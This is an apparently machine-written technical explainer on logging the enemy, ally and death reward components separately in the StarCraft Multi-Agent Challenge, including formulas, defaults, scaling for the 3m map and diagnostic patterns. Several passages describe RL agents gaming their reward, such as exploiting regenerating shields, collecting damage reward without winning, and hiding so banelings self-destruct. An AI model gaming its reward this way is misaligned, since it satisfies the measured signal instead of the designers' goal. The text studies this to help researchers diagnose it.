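# Logging ally, enemy and death rewards separately to diagnose multi-agent training

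## The StarCraft task and its shared reward

Reward-component logging means recording each term of a training reward as its own curve, alongside the sum that the learning algorithm uses. Researchers who train agents by trial and error often build the reward from several terms, and if they watch only the sum, they may be unable to tell what the agents have learned. This is harder still in cooperative games, where the whole team receives one number per step. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a widely used set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, that number can combine damage to enemies, damage to allies, and deaths on either side.

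### Learning from reward, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, in practice usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (in SMAC, one battle). Most algorithms discount that sum, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return from step t is

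$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At γ = 0.99, the setting in the original SMAC experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

A value function predicts this return, the discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its current policy. An action-value function, written Q, predicts the same thing for a given state and first action. An agent with an accurate Q can act well by taking the action with the highest value.

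In cooperative multi-agent learning, each agent observes only part of the state and must act on its own history of observations and actions. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the state and the whole team's actions, so the reward alone doesn't show which agents were responsible for it. This setting is formally called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

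*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two failures that a shared reward can cause. In the first, an agent is rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, so it learns from a signal unrelated to its own action. In the second, one agent learns a useful policy first, and the other learns to do very little because its exploration interferes with the first agent and lowers the team's reward. The paper calls this second failure the "lazy agent" problem and gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals scored. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting, even though the team's return may well be rising.

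Because training usually happens in a simulator, algorithms can use the full state while they learn, provided that each agent afterwards acts on its own observations alone. Three algorithms of this kind recur in the SMAC literature:

- VDN (value-decomposition networks), from Sunehag and colleagues, learns one value per agent and adds them up to get the team's value.
- QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, replaces the plain sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises.
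- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested widely, trains the policies directly, with the help of a value function that takes global information as input during training only.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the economy and construction of a full StarCraft II game and keeps only micromanagement, the control of individual units in a fight. A separate learning agent controls each allied unit. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shields and type of units within a sight range of nine, and cannot tell a dead teammate from one outside this range. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within a range of six. The benchmark disables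 the game's automatic return fire for allied units, so a unit fires only when its agent orders it to.

The 14 scenarios in the published benchmark range from two units against one to 27 marines against 30. Researchers also still use 3m, a battle between two teams of three marines that is in the code repository but not among the 14. Winning the harder scenarios takes techniques that human players practise. In focus fire, the team kills one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a target that is already about to die. In kiting, a unit draws enemies into a chase while staying out of their reach.

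The opponent does not learn, so a lasting change in a training curve cannot come from the opponent adapting. Samvelyan and colleagues described it as StarCraft's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level, but it seems to be simpler than that. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, found the enemy's behaviour suspiciously plain and tested it in three scenarios. They varied the difficulty level with the random seed fixed, and then removed the AI player from the game. The enemy units behaved identically every time. They concluded that the units' only order comes from a script in the map file, which sends them towards a point near the allies' starting position and has them attack whatever they meet on the way.

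A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. Researchers report the win rate. In the original protocol, they pause training every 10,000 steps, run 32 test battles with exploration switched off, and record the percentage in which the team kills every enemy. By default, the agents train instead on a denser reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle, scaled to a maximum of about 20 per battle. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Samvelyan and colleagues encourage everyone to use the default so that results stay comparable.

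### Two things called decomposition

A reward component is one named term of a reward, which the environment adds to other terms to get the total for a step:

$$r_t = c_{1,t} + c_{2,t} + \dots + c_{K,t}$$

SMAC's code has three reward components that matter during a battle. The enemy component covers damage to enemies, the ally component covers damage to allies, and the death component covers units killed and, in one setting, units lost. The environment computes all three when calculating the total reward, so recording them requires no estimation, but the user has to retrieve them separately. In the example code in the *SMAC* repository, which the Oxford research group WhiRL maintains, each step returns a single reward, and the script adds it to a running total for the episode.

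The literature also uses "decomposition" for something quite different, namely the way VDN splits the team's value among the agents:

$$Q_{tot} \approx Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

Here h is an agent's history and a is its action. VDN learns these terms by comparing their sum with the team's reward and passing the error back through the addition to each agent's network. It never requires any single Q to be the value of a particular reward. Rashid and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, each term is not a value function, because it does not estimate an expected return on its own. It would therefore be a mistake to read the second agent's Q as that agent's contribution.

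In one step of a 3m battle, two marines might finish off an enemy while the third takes a hit. Splitting the reward by component gives the exact amounts for damage dealt, for the kill and, if the reward counts allied losses, for damage taken, but it doesn't show which marine fired. Splitting it by agent gives an estimate for each marine's action, without separating damage from kills. Training with VDN allows both splits at once, and it is even possible to learn a separate value prediction for each component. This report covers the split by component.

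### What the total and the win rate leave out

The total can rise for reasons that have little to do with skill. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team acting at random collects a return of around 10 out of a possible 20 on the map with 27 marines against 30. With so many units, nearly all the reward is for damage and kills rather than for winning. On the same map, three of the four learning algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tried, including VDN, finished training with a win rate of zero. A team can therefore earn half the maximum return without ever winning or having learned anything.

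The total reward can also hide what a team has learned on small maps. Suppose two teams lose every battle on 3m. One spreads its fire and takes a third of the health from each enemy marine, while the other concentrates its fire and kills one marine. Both deal the same damage and have the same win rate, but only the second has begun to learn focus fire. Their total rewards differ only by the bonus for one kill, which a little extra damage could match.

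Winning teams can be just as hard to tell apart. The default reward ignores allied losses, so a victory on 3m with one marine left standing earns the same reward as a victory with all three. Michalski and colleagues watched trained agents play three long-range stalkers against five zealots, a scenario that calls for kiting. The stalkers grew careless once few zealots remained. Michalski and colleagues guessed that the agents had no reason to be careful because nothing penalized dying. This interpretation rests on recorded play, not a controlled test, but the default reward does lack such a penalty. Unwanted behaviour can also raise the total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how agents learned to exploit enemy shields that regenerate.

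The win rate measures what researchers care about, but it may not change for long stretches of training. On the corridor map, where six zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings, three of the four algorithms in the 2019 study finished at 0% and the fourth, QMIX, at 1%. Two years later, after more tuning and up to ten million steps of training, Yu and colleagues reported 84% for QMIX and 100% for MAPPO on the same map. Before the win rate climbs to such levels, there is a period when it stays at or near zero while the team's behaviour changes a good deal.

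The test is also coarse, because it has only 32 battles and each win adds about three percentage points to the win rate. A team that wins one battle in a hundred on average will score zero in about 72% of its evaluations.

The same complaint comes up outside StarCraft. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026) cite the cooking game Overcooked, in which agents trained with copies of themselves scored well together but worse with humans. Researchers watched the games and found that this was because the agents used one of the two cooking pots, while the humans used both. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model investigate training records and write new reward functions. The model found a similar case in another kitchen, where the second pot stayed empty through all eight recorded episodes.

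Watching games is a good way to diagnose training, and SMAC can save replays, but it is slow and nobody watches every checkpoint of every run. Curves of the separate reward components are much quicker to check and cover the whole of training.

The choice of reward terms can greatly affect the result. In a battle of five marines against six, agents trained with Urgun's first draft of a reward won 22 of 256 test battles. Agents trained with a revised reward, using the same training budget and random seed, won 238. The revision removed penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared incentive to preserve the team, and reworked the terms for attacking, evading and the end of the battle. Because so many terms changed at once and only one seed was used, the improvement can't be attributed to any one term.

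### From SMAC to SMACv2, SMAClite and SMAX

Within a few years, algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) then trained policies that received only the current timestep and the agent's identity. On several maps, such as the one with three stalkers and five zealots a side, these policies did as well as policies with normal observations. They failed completely on only four maps. SMAC starts each scenario with the same units in the same places, so a team can do well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Clean curves for the separate reward components on an easy SMAC map may therefore reflect a memorized routine.

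SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions in every episode and gives units their true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of two. The blind policy learned nothing useful on any SMACv2 map. The ordinary algorithms also struggled, and their win rates on the maps with 20 units against 23 were so low that the win rate is again a poor guide to progress there.

Two other projects avoid running StarCraft II, which is slow, closed-source and memory-intensive. SMAClite, from Michalski and colleagues, rebuilds the battles in Python and needs about 100 MB of memory, compared with about 600 MB for SMAC. SMAX, part of the JaxMARL library from Rutherford and colleagues, runs on graphics processors, and a single training run can be up to 31 times faster than on SMAC.

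SMAX is only an approximate copy of the StarCraft task. It has no shields or healing units, and its scripted opponent is better at hunting down enemies. It also always assigns half of the maximum return to reducing enemy health and half to winning. This split fixes the worst of the 27-against-30 problem, because an average return above half the maximum now means that the team wins at least some battles. The split does not help distinguish one losing team from another.

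Papers from 2026 use SMAC, SMACv2 and SMAX. *MA-JEPA* (2026) runs its main comparison on eight original SMAC maps, while *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses both SMAC and SMACv2. *MASTARS* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) also use both, and learn from recorded battles, including some on the 3m map. Urgun worked in SMAX, which *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) also uses. Returns are not comparable across these environments, and WhiRL warns that even within SMAC, performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II.

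Newer designs separate measurement from reward entirely. MARL-BattleGrounds, which Hawili and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives a reward of +1, −1 or 0 only at the end of the game, but records up to 11,192 metrics per game, including how much the healer healed each ally. SMAC's reward components are far less detailed, but they are the quantities its agents train on.

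## How the three components are computed

SMAC calculates its battle reward by comparing the state of the units at the end of the current step with their state at the end of the previous one. Eight of the game's own smaller steps, about half a second of game time, pass in between. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on exploration in cooperative teams, describes the calculation in an appendix, using the variable names from SMAC's code.

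### From health points to a reward

Write $h_{i,t}$ for the health plus shield points of unit $i$ after step $t$, and $w$ for the ally-penalty weight. The enemy component (delta_enemy in the code) and the ally component (delta_ally) are then

$$\text{enemy}_t = \sum_{i \in \text{enemies}} (h_{i,t-1} - h_{i,t})$$

$$\text{ally}_t = w \sum_{j \in \text{allies}} (h_{j,t-1} - h_{j,t})$$

The ally and enemy components are both positive when units lose health, so a rising ally curve is bad for the team. Either component can be negative in a step if units recover more health than they lose, which happens when Protoss shields recharge or a healing unit is active.

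SMAC then looks for new deaths, meaning units whose health has just reached zero. It keeps a record of earlier deaths so that each one counts only once. Whatever health the dying unit had left goes into the enemy or ally component as usual, and the death itself goes into the death component (delta_deaths). If $K_t$ enemies and $L_t$ allies die during the step, and $d$ is the value of a death, the positive-only reward uses

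$$\text{death}_t = d\,K_t$$

and the signed reward uses

$$\text{death}_t = d\,(K_t - w L_t)$$

The components combine differently in the two settings. The positive-only reward, which is the default, is

$$r_t = |\text{enemy}_t + \text{death}_t|$$

and the signed reward is

$$r_t = \text{enemy}_t + \text{death}_t - \text{ally}_t$$

According to Gupta and colleagues, the absolute value is meant to keep the reward positive when enemy shields regenerate, but it also rewards the team for steps in which enemies recover.

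Take one step of a 3m battle, where each marine's shot removes 6 health points. Two allied marines shoot an enemy that has 9 points left and kill it. The third hits an undamaged enemy, which drops from 45 to 39. Meanwhile one ally drops from 45 to 39 and another, already down to 3, dies. The enemy component is 9 + 6 = 15. With the default weight of 0.5, the ally component is half of 6 + 3, which is 4.5. The positive-only reward counts 10 for the kill and ignores the dead ally, so it comes to 25. In the signed reward the death component is 10 − 5 = 5, and the total is 15 + 5 − 4.5 = 15.5. (SMAC afterwards divides these raw numbers by a constant.)

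The three shots in this example carried 18 points of damage, but the enemy component shows 15 because a unit cannot lose more health than it has. The other 3 points are overkill, wasted damage that good focus fire avoids. None of the three components records overkill, so measuring it would require counting the shots fired.

Something useful happens when the enemy component is summed over a whole battle without discounting. Every intermediate health value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel:

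$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{enemy}_t = \sum_{i \in \text{enemies}} (h_{i,0} - h_{i,T})$$

Over an episode, the enemy component adds up to the enemy team's starting health and shields minus its final health and shields. If an enemy recharges 20 shield points and the agents shoot them off again, the sum stays the same. The total can therefore never exceed the enemy team's starting health and shields, however long the battle lasts. The ally component behaves the same way, apart from the factor $w$. In the positive-only reward, the absolute value prevents negative steps from cancelling positive ones.

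### Settings and defaults

SMAC's constructor, the code that sets up the environment, takes these settings as arguments:

| Setting in the code | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| reward_only_positive | True | Chooses the positive-only reward; False gives the signed reward |
| reward_death_value | 10 | Value of one death ($d$ above) |
| reward_negative_scale | 0.5 | Ally-penalty weight ($w$ above) |
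| reward_win | 200 | Bonus on the last step of a won battle |
| reward_defeat | 0 | Added on the last step of a lost battle |
| reward_scale_rate | 20 | Maximum return that the scaling aims for |
| reward_sparse | False | True replaces everything above with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss |

The ally-penalty weight defaults to 0.5, but it has no effect under the default reward, which is positive-only. If a paper reports "default settings" and a weight of 0.5, its agents probably received no penalty for losing allies. The weight applies only if the researcher switches to the signed reward. Allied and enemy units then count equally at a weight of 1, and an ally counts half as much as an enemy at 0.5.

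Setting the weight to 0 in the signed reward differs from using the positive-only reward, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Both ignore allied losses, but only the positive-only reward takes an absolute value. The notation in papers doesn't always distinguish the two. In their main text, Gupta and colleagues write p = 0 to mean no punishment, but in their appendix they treat the original reward and the signed reward at p = 0 as separate conditions. They also use p for an unrelated quantity, the penalty for a failed capture in a predator-and-prey game.

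One version of the SMAC paper, by Samvelyan and colleagues, describes the default reward as covering damage dealt and received, with a possible penalty for allied deaths. The code can include all of these, but by default it leaves out damage received and allied deaths. Samvelyan and colleagues allow researchers to adjust the reward through these settings, although they "strongly discourage" tuning a different reward for each scenario. Two papers can therefore follow the benchmark's rules but train on different rewards, in which case their reward curves may not measure the same thing, even though their win rates do.

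### Scaling, worked out for 3m

The raw numbers depend heavily on the size of the battle, so SMAC divides every reward by a constant. It adds up the enemy team's full health and shields, the bonuses for killing all of them and the bonus for winning, then divides by 20:

$$\text{divisor} = \frac{\text{enemy health and shields} + d \times \text{number of enemies} + \text{win bonus}}{20}$$

A marine in StarCraft II has 45 health points and no shields. SMAC leaves enemy units as they are in the game, so the ordinary figure applies. For 3m this gives

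$$3 \times 45 + 3 \times 10 + 200 = 135 + 30 + 200 = 365, \qquad \frac{365}{20} = 18.25$$

After division by 18.25, removing all the enemies' health is worth 7.40, the three kills together are worth 1.64, and the win is worth 10.96, for a total of 20. The step in the earlier example earns 25 / 18.25 = 1.37 under the positive-only reward and 0.85 under the signed one.

These figures also give similar returns for the two losing teams in the previous section. The team that spread its fire collects 45 / 18.25 = 2.47, and the team that killed a marine collects 55 / 18.25 = 3.01. If the first team did 10 more points of damage, less than two shots' worth, the totals would be equal. A team that kills two marines and leaves the third with one health point still loses, with a return of 8.44.

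The win bonus stays at 200 however many units take part, so its share of the maximum shrinks as battles grow. The calculation for the maps where every unit is a marine is simple enough to do by hand:

| Map | Enemy health | Kill bonuses | Win bonus | Divisor | Win bonus after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 135 | 30 | 200 | 18.25 | 10.96 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 270 | 60 | 200 | 26.50 | 7.55 |
| 8m | 360 | 80 | 200 | 32.00 | 6.25 |
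| 25m | 1,125 | 250 | 200 | 78.75 | 2.54 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 1,350 | 300 | 200 | 92.50 | 2.16 |

On 3m, winning accounts for more than half of the maximum return. On the map with 27 marines against 30, damage and kills account for nearly 18 of the 20 points.

Scaled curves can't be compared across maps. Taking all the health from one enemy marine adds 2.47 to the scaled enemy component on 3m and 0.49 on 27m_vs_30m. It is better to log the components in raw health points and store the divisor once per run.

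The divisor does not include the allied side, so the return can fall below zero under the signed reward, by an amount that depends on the ally-penalty weight. At a weight of 0.5, a 3m team that dies without landing a shot loses half of 135 points for its health and half of 30 for its deaths, which gives a return of −82.5 raw points, or −4.5 after scaling. At a weight of 1, the scaled return is −9.0.

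The default reward has a nominal maximum of 20, but Michalski and colleagues warn that health and shield regeneration can push the return above it. With the signed reward, the undiscounted return never exceeds 20 at the default scaling because of the cancellation shown earlier. The positive-only reward has no such limit on maps where enemies can recover.

### Getting the components into a log

A call to SMAC's step function returns the reward, a flag for the end of the battle and a dictionary of extra information. The dictionary does not contain the three components, which exist only as temporary variables inside the reward function. A researcher who wants to plot the components can edit that function to save them, or write a wrapper that stores each unit's previous health and repeats the calculation.

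The log also needs a column for the win bonus, because SMAC adds it after the battle reward and none of the three components includes it. With that column in place, there is a simple test of whether the log is right. For a positive-only run on 3m, the expression

$$\frac{|\text{enemy}_t + \text{death}_t| + \text{win}_t}{18.25}$$

should reproduce the reward at every step, where $\text{win}_t$ is 200 on the last step of a victory and 0 otherwise. If it fails, the usual suspects would be a missing scale factor, a changed setting or an absolute value applied in the wrong place. The test has to be done step by step. Averages over many steps won't do, because the absolute value of an average can differ from the average of absolute values.

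Under the positive-only reward, SMAC computes the ally component but leaves it out of the total. Its curve is still informative, but it shows a side effect of training. A team may take less damage over time because it kills enemies faster, or because marines that stay alive can keep earning reward for the damage they deal. The agents get no reward for taking less damage. A falling ally curve in such a run is therefore no evidence that they are optimizing for survival, and a rising one doesn't mean the learning algorithm has failed to optimize the reward.

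The weight also distorts the logged ally component, because SMAC multiplies the component by it before the value can be logged. If two teams lose the same amount of health, but one is trained at a weight of 1 and the other at 0.5, the first team's curve is twice as high. At a weight of 0, the curve stays at zero even if the whole team dies in every battle. Dividing by the weight recovers the real damage unless the weight is 0, in which case the wrapper has to record allied health directly.

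With the signed reward, the death component has a different problem because it subtracts losses from kills. At a weight of 0.5, one kill and two losses in the same step give 10 − 10 = 0, the same value as a step in which nobody dies. Sums over an episode are also ambiguous, so very different battles can look the same on the curve. On 3m, a total of 5 could come from a defeat in which the team killed two marines and lost all three of its own (20 − 15), or from a timeout with one death on each side (10 − 5).

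Separate death counts solve this, and SMAC already supplies them. *Source code for mindspore_rl.environment.sc2_environment* (2022), a wrapper that connects SMAC to Huawei's reinforcement-learning library, reads three entries from the dictionary of extra information: whether the team won, how many allies are dead and how many enemies are dead. The counts are running totals, so the deaths in one step are the difference between two successive readings. Before the first step, when the dictionary is still empty, the wrapper returns a placeholder of five dead allies on every map, including 3m, where the team has only three units.

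### The same names for different rewards

Curves labelled "enemy damage" in two papers may measure different things. SMAClite, the Python rebuild of SMAC, keeps the 10 points per kill, the 200 for a win and the scaling to 20. But SMAC's enemy component is the net change in enemy health, while Michalski and colleagues define SMAClite's as the health that enemies lose to attacks, with nothing deducted when they heal. If a healer restores 20 points to an enemy and the agents remove them again, SMAClite's damage total rises by 20 and SMAC's does not change. The two measures agree on 3m, where no unit heals.

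SMAX departs further from the original by splitting its reward evenly between enemy health and winning, with no kill bonus or other counterpart to the death component. Winning is worth half the maximum reward at every team size, whereas in SMAC its share falls from 55% on 3m to 11% with 27 marines against 30.

The documentation for DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement-learning framework with its own SMAC environment, describes another variant. Its dense reward is enemy health removed minus the team's own health lost, plus 20 points for each enemy destroyed, twice SMAC's default, and 200 for victory. However, the example configuration on the same page turns on the positive-only setting. If that setting works as it does in SMAC, the example's reward excludes allied damage and the description is wrong for it. The names can also confuse readers, because the framework calls the dense reward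 "fake_reward" and reports its sum as the episode return, but describes the final reward from the step function as whether the team won.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes its dense reward as the standard one in PyMARL, the training framework released with SMAC. Its reward table lists +200 for a win, +10 for an enemy death and −5 for an allied death. The −5 matches the signed reward at a weight of 0.5, not the positive-only default.

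Wu and colleagues' table lists the health terms as minus the enemy's remaining health and plus the ally's remaining health, whereas SMAC uses the change in health since the previous step. Taken literally, the table means that an enemy marine that survives for ten steps on 20 health points would reduce the team's reward by 200 points, as much as the entire win bonus, while in SMAC it would not reduce the reward at all. The team would also be rewarded or penalized at every step for the current balance of health, which matters because a battle on the 3m map can last up to 60 steps, according to D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*. Since Wu and colleagues say they follow the standard reward, the entries are more likely a loose description of the usual health differences. Someone trying to reproduce the curves would still need the code or the settings file to be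 sure.

"Sparse reward" also has several meanings. SMAC's sparse option gives −1 for a loss, but DI-engine's documentation lists 0 for a loss in the original environment. Wu and colleagues remove only the health terms and keep the values for deaths and winning. Under their version, a 3m team that kills two marines before losing all of its own gets 20 − 15 = +5 before any scaling, while SMAC's sparse option would give it −1.

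The game version is also worth recording. SMAC reads each enemy's maximum health and shields from the running game, so a patch that changes a unit's health also changes the divisor, and the same raw damage produces a different scaled reward. WhiRL notes that the results in the SMAC paper come from StarCraft II 4.6.2, not 4.10.

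## What separate curves show that the total hides

The most useful log has one row per battle, with the sum of each reward component. Training curves are then averages of these rows, and anyone who doubts an average can check the individual battles.

### What to record

SMAC already supplies part of the row. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.libs.smacv2*, a wrapper that runs SMACv2 and the old SMAC maps, lists the win flag, the two death counts and whether the battle hit its time limit. WhiRL's example scripts for SMAC and SMACv2 discard all four entries. BenchMARL, a library for comparing multi-agent algorithms, logs the win rate and the share of battles that hit the time limit, but not deaths or damage.

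The researcher therefore has to add the damage from an edited reward function or a wrapper. The training script sums the components and writes the row when the battle ends.

Death counts are running totals, so the row should hold their last reading, not their sum. If a marine dies at step 10 of a 30-step battle, adding up the readings counts that death 21 times. The PyTorch wrapper fills missing readings with zeros, which makes them look like readings from a battle in which nobody died.

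The row should also include allied health lost in raw points, next to the weighted ally component. Gupta and colleagues write a reward as a list of measured features multiplied by a list of weights, and the same split suits a log. With the raw features logged, a researcher can calculate what a battle would have scored at a different ally-penalty weight without rerunning it. This only re-scores old behaviour, and agents trained at the other weight might have fought differently.

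Training and evaluation battles need separate logs because agents sometimes act at random during training to explore. In the QMIX settings that Ellis and colleagues used, the chance of a random action falls from 100% to 5% over the first 100,000 steps. A damage curve from training battles can change during that period even if the network has learned nothing. The remaining 5% still matters because each agent has its own chance of acting at random. At least one agent does so on about 14% of steps in a team of three and 75% in a team of 27. The higher rate adds a lot of noise to a tactic like focus fire.

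It makes sense to take the component curves from the same exploration-free battles that Samvelyan and colleagues use for the win rate. BenchMARL's two figures are labelled "collection", meaning they describe the battles it gathers for training. Training battles are still worth logging because the algorithm learns from them.

### Two battles with the same total

The two 3m outcomes that shared a death component of 5 in the previous section can also share a total. Both battles use the signed reward with an ally-penalty weight of 0.5. In episode A, the team kills two marines and loses all three of its own. In episode B, each side loses one marine, and the two surviving allies then stay out of reach until time runs out. To keep the sums simple, suppose that every unit that took damage died. In raw points, before SMAC applies its scaling constant, the totals are

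$$A: \; 90 + 5 - 67.5 = 27.5 \qquad\qquad B: \; 45 + 5 - 22.5 = 27.5$$

The rows in the log would look like this:

| Entry | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy component | 90 | 45 |
| Allied health lost, raw | 135 | 45 |
| Ally component | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Enemies killed | 2 | 1 |
| Allies lost | 3 | 1 |
| Death component | 5 | 5 |
| Won | no | no |
| Hit the time limit | no | yes |
| Total, signed reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
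| Total, positive-only reward | 110 | 55 |

The total, the win flag and the death component are the same for a team that fought to the last marine and a team that broke off after one exchange. The enemy and ally components differ, and so do the separate counts of kills and losses. The time-limit entry would also differ, but it doesn't measure how much fighting took place.

It doesn't take a special choice of numbers to produce such a tie. On 3m, a kill is worth 55 points in all, and at a weight of 0.5 a loss costs half as much. With $K$ kills and $L$ losses, and no damage to survivors, a battle that the team does not win scores

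$$\text{total} = 55K - 27.5L = 27.5\,(2K - L), \qquad \text{death component} = 5\,(2K - L)$$

The total is always 5.5 times the death component, so plotting that component separately adds no information in these battles. The twelve possible outcomes short of a win, from zero to two kills and from zero to three losses, produce only eight different totals. A team that hides for the whole battle scores 0, and so does a team that kills one marine and loses two. Damage to surviving units adds many more ways for different battles to reach the same total.

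These are undiscounted sums. The learning algorithm discounts later rewards, so its returns for A and B would usually differ somewhat, depending on when the damage and deaths occurred.

The tie also depends on the weight. At a weight of $w$, episode A scores $110 - 165w$ and episode B scores $55 - 55w$, so they tie only at $w = 0.5$. A scores higher below that weight and B scores higher above it. At a weight of 1, A scores −55 and B scores 0. Under the positive-only reward, A scores twice as much as B. The formula in DI-engine's documentation, applied as written, gives A −5 and B 20. Because the choice of formula can change which battle scores higher, a reader who has only the totals cannot tell how much of a difference between two curves comes from the fighting and how much from the formula.

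### Patterns and their rival explanations

Some combinations of curves suggest a particular behaviour, but each of them has at least one other plausible cause.

| Pattern | Behaviour it suggests | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies without kills | Fire spread over many targets | Focused fire on one tough unit, cut short by defeat or the time limit | Health of each surviving enemy at the end |
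| Little damage on either side | Avoiding the fight | The team has not found the enemy | Distance to the nearest enemy; replays |
| High damage with heavy losses | Bad trades | The map can only be won through sacrifice | Allied losses in won and lost battles, plotted separately |
| Rising damage with a flat win rate | Collecting damage reward with tactics that cannot win | Progress that has not yet produced wins | Enemies left in the team's best battles; replays; longer training |

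A marine on 3m survives seven shots with 3 health points left, so a team could land 21 shots and remove 126 of the enemy's 135 health points without killing anyone. On maps where every enemy is a marine, subtracting 45 points per kill from the enemy component gives the damage done to enemies that survived. If one survivor took most of that damage, the team was probably focusing its fire and ran out of time or marines, but if all the survivors took some, the team was spreading its fire.

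The same pattern on the allied side is often a good sign. On the map with eight marines a side, Samvelyan and colleagues saw QMIX units retreat from the firing line after taking heavy damage. In a battle of two stalkers against a spine crawler, a fixed defensive structure, the agents learned to make the enemy switch targets whenever one stalker was badly hurt. Teams that do this take plenty of damage but lose few units. Plotting allied damage and allied deaths separately would reveal this skill, which a single ally curve would not.

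If the curves show little damage on either side in SMAC, the team is probably keeping away from the enemy on purpose, or has at least learned movements with that effect, because the enemy comes to the allies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) introduces offensive scenarios in which the agents must first find the enemy and get no reward until they damage one. An enemy component near zero would be normal there for a team that is still searching. Distance to the enemy distinguishes the two cases fairly well, because a team that avoids combat moves away when enemies come into sight, while a lost team never sees them.

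A team that deals high damage but takes heavy losses may be fighting poorly, or the map may require sacrifices. In so_many_banelings, seven zealots face 32 banelings, Zerg units that explode on contact, and Samvelyan and colleagues say that the agents have to sacrifice themselves. If the team wins sometimes, its losses in victories and defeats can be compared. If it loses as many units in victories as in defeats, winning on that map may require those losses. If it loses few units in victories and many in defeats, poor fighting is the more likely cause.

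Damage can rise while the win rate stays flat. On the corridor map, Samvelyan and colleagues describe agents stuck in a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change improves. The agents were "merely damaging the enemy units for reward" instead of first moving to the narrow passage, where the enemy could not surround them. None of the algorithms had a directed exploration method that might have led them there. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* warns more generally that agents may settle on behaviour that serves one reward component because it is easier to optimize than the others. It suggests tracking statistics for each component to catch this.

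The explanation fits corridor well, but Samvelyan and colleagues support it with win rates and a description of the behaviour, not with damage curves. The rival explanation also has some support. In an early version of their paper, with twelve runs per algorithm, QMIX has a median win rate of 0% on corridor after ten million steps, but its best run reached 75%. At least one run therefore learned to win where the median showed no progress, and Yu and colleagues later got high win rates on this map with more tuning. A flat win rate with rising damage is a reason to look at the replays, and perhaps to train for longer, before changing the reward.

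Average remaining enemy health adds little to the damage curve, because on a map without healing it is just starting health minus damage dealt. The number of enemies left in the team's best battles is more informative. If average damage rises while even the best battles end with ten enemies alive, the team is dealing damage more consistently but is still far from winning. A win may be close if only one or two enemies survive the best battles.

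Replays settle many of these questions, and the PyTorch guide recommends watching agents because learning curves can miss bugs and exploits. WhiRL explains that PyMARL users make replays by reloading a saved network and running it in test mode, without exploration. SMAC's replay function saves every battle since the game client started, so the log should number the battles. A researcher can then find the rows that show a pattern most clearly and watch those battles, instead of hoping that a random replay contains it.

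### Enemy losses that the team did not cause

The enemy component includes health lost from any cause, not only from allied attacks, and banelings die when they explode. Ellis and colleagues report that in SMACv2 scenarios with many banelings, the agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners. If the enemy banelings then blew themselves up, the team won by default.

The component curves of such a team could match those of a team that had mastered careful fighting at long range. A baneling has 30 health points, so each explosion adds 30 to the enemy component and 10 for the kill, just as if the agents had shot it. Damage and kills would rise with the win rate, and the ally component would stay low if the explosions hit few allies.

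The log doesn't include a count of attack orders. With one, we could compare the enemy health lost on steps when agents were attacking with the health lost on steps when none were. The match wouldn't be perfect, since some shots take time to land, but a team that wins with hardly any attack orders is clearly not winning by shooting. The count still couldn't attribute every point, because if an agent attacks one baneling while another baneling explodes, the enemy component includes both losses.

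Ellis and colleagues mention the hiding in a single sentence of their supplement and don't say how often it happened or how many banelings it took. They responded by giving each Zerg unit in SMACv2 only a 10% chance of being a baneling. The WhiRL instructions also describe the hiding and recommend testing the scenarios after changing these probabilities.

Whether hiding is a fault depends on the purpose of the scenario. On so_many_banelings in the original SMAC, agents are meant to spread out, because this limits how many zealots each explosion can hurt. QMIX learned to do this and had a median win rate of 100%, while the agents of two other algorithms stayed too close together and did worse. Much the same tactic is unwanted in SMAC's successor. The enemy component would be high in both cases, but this would not show that the agents had learned to attack.

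### What averages do to the curves

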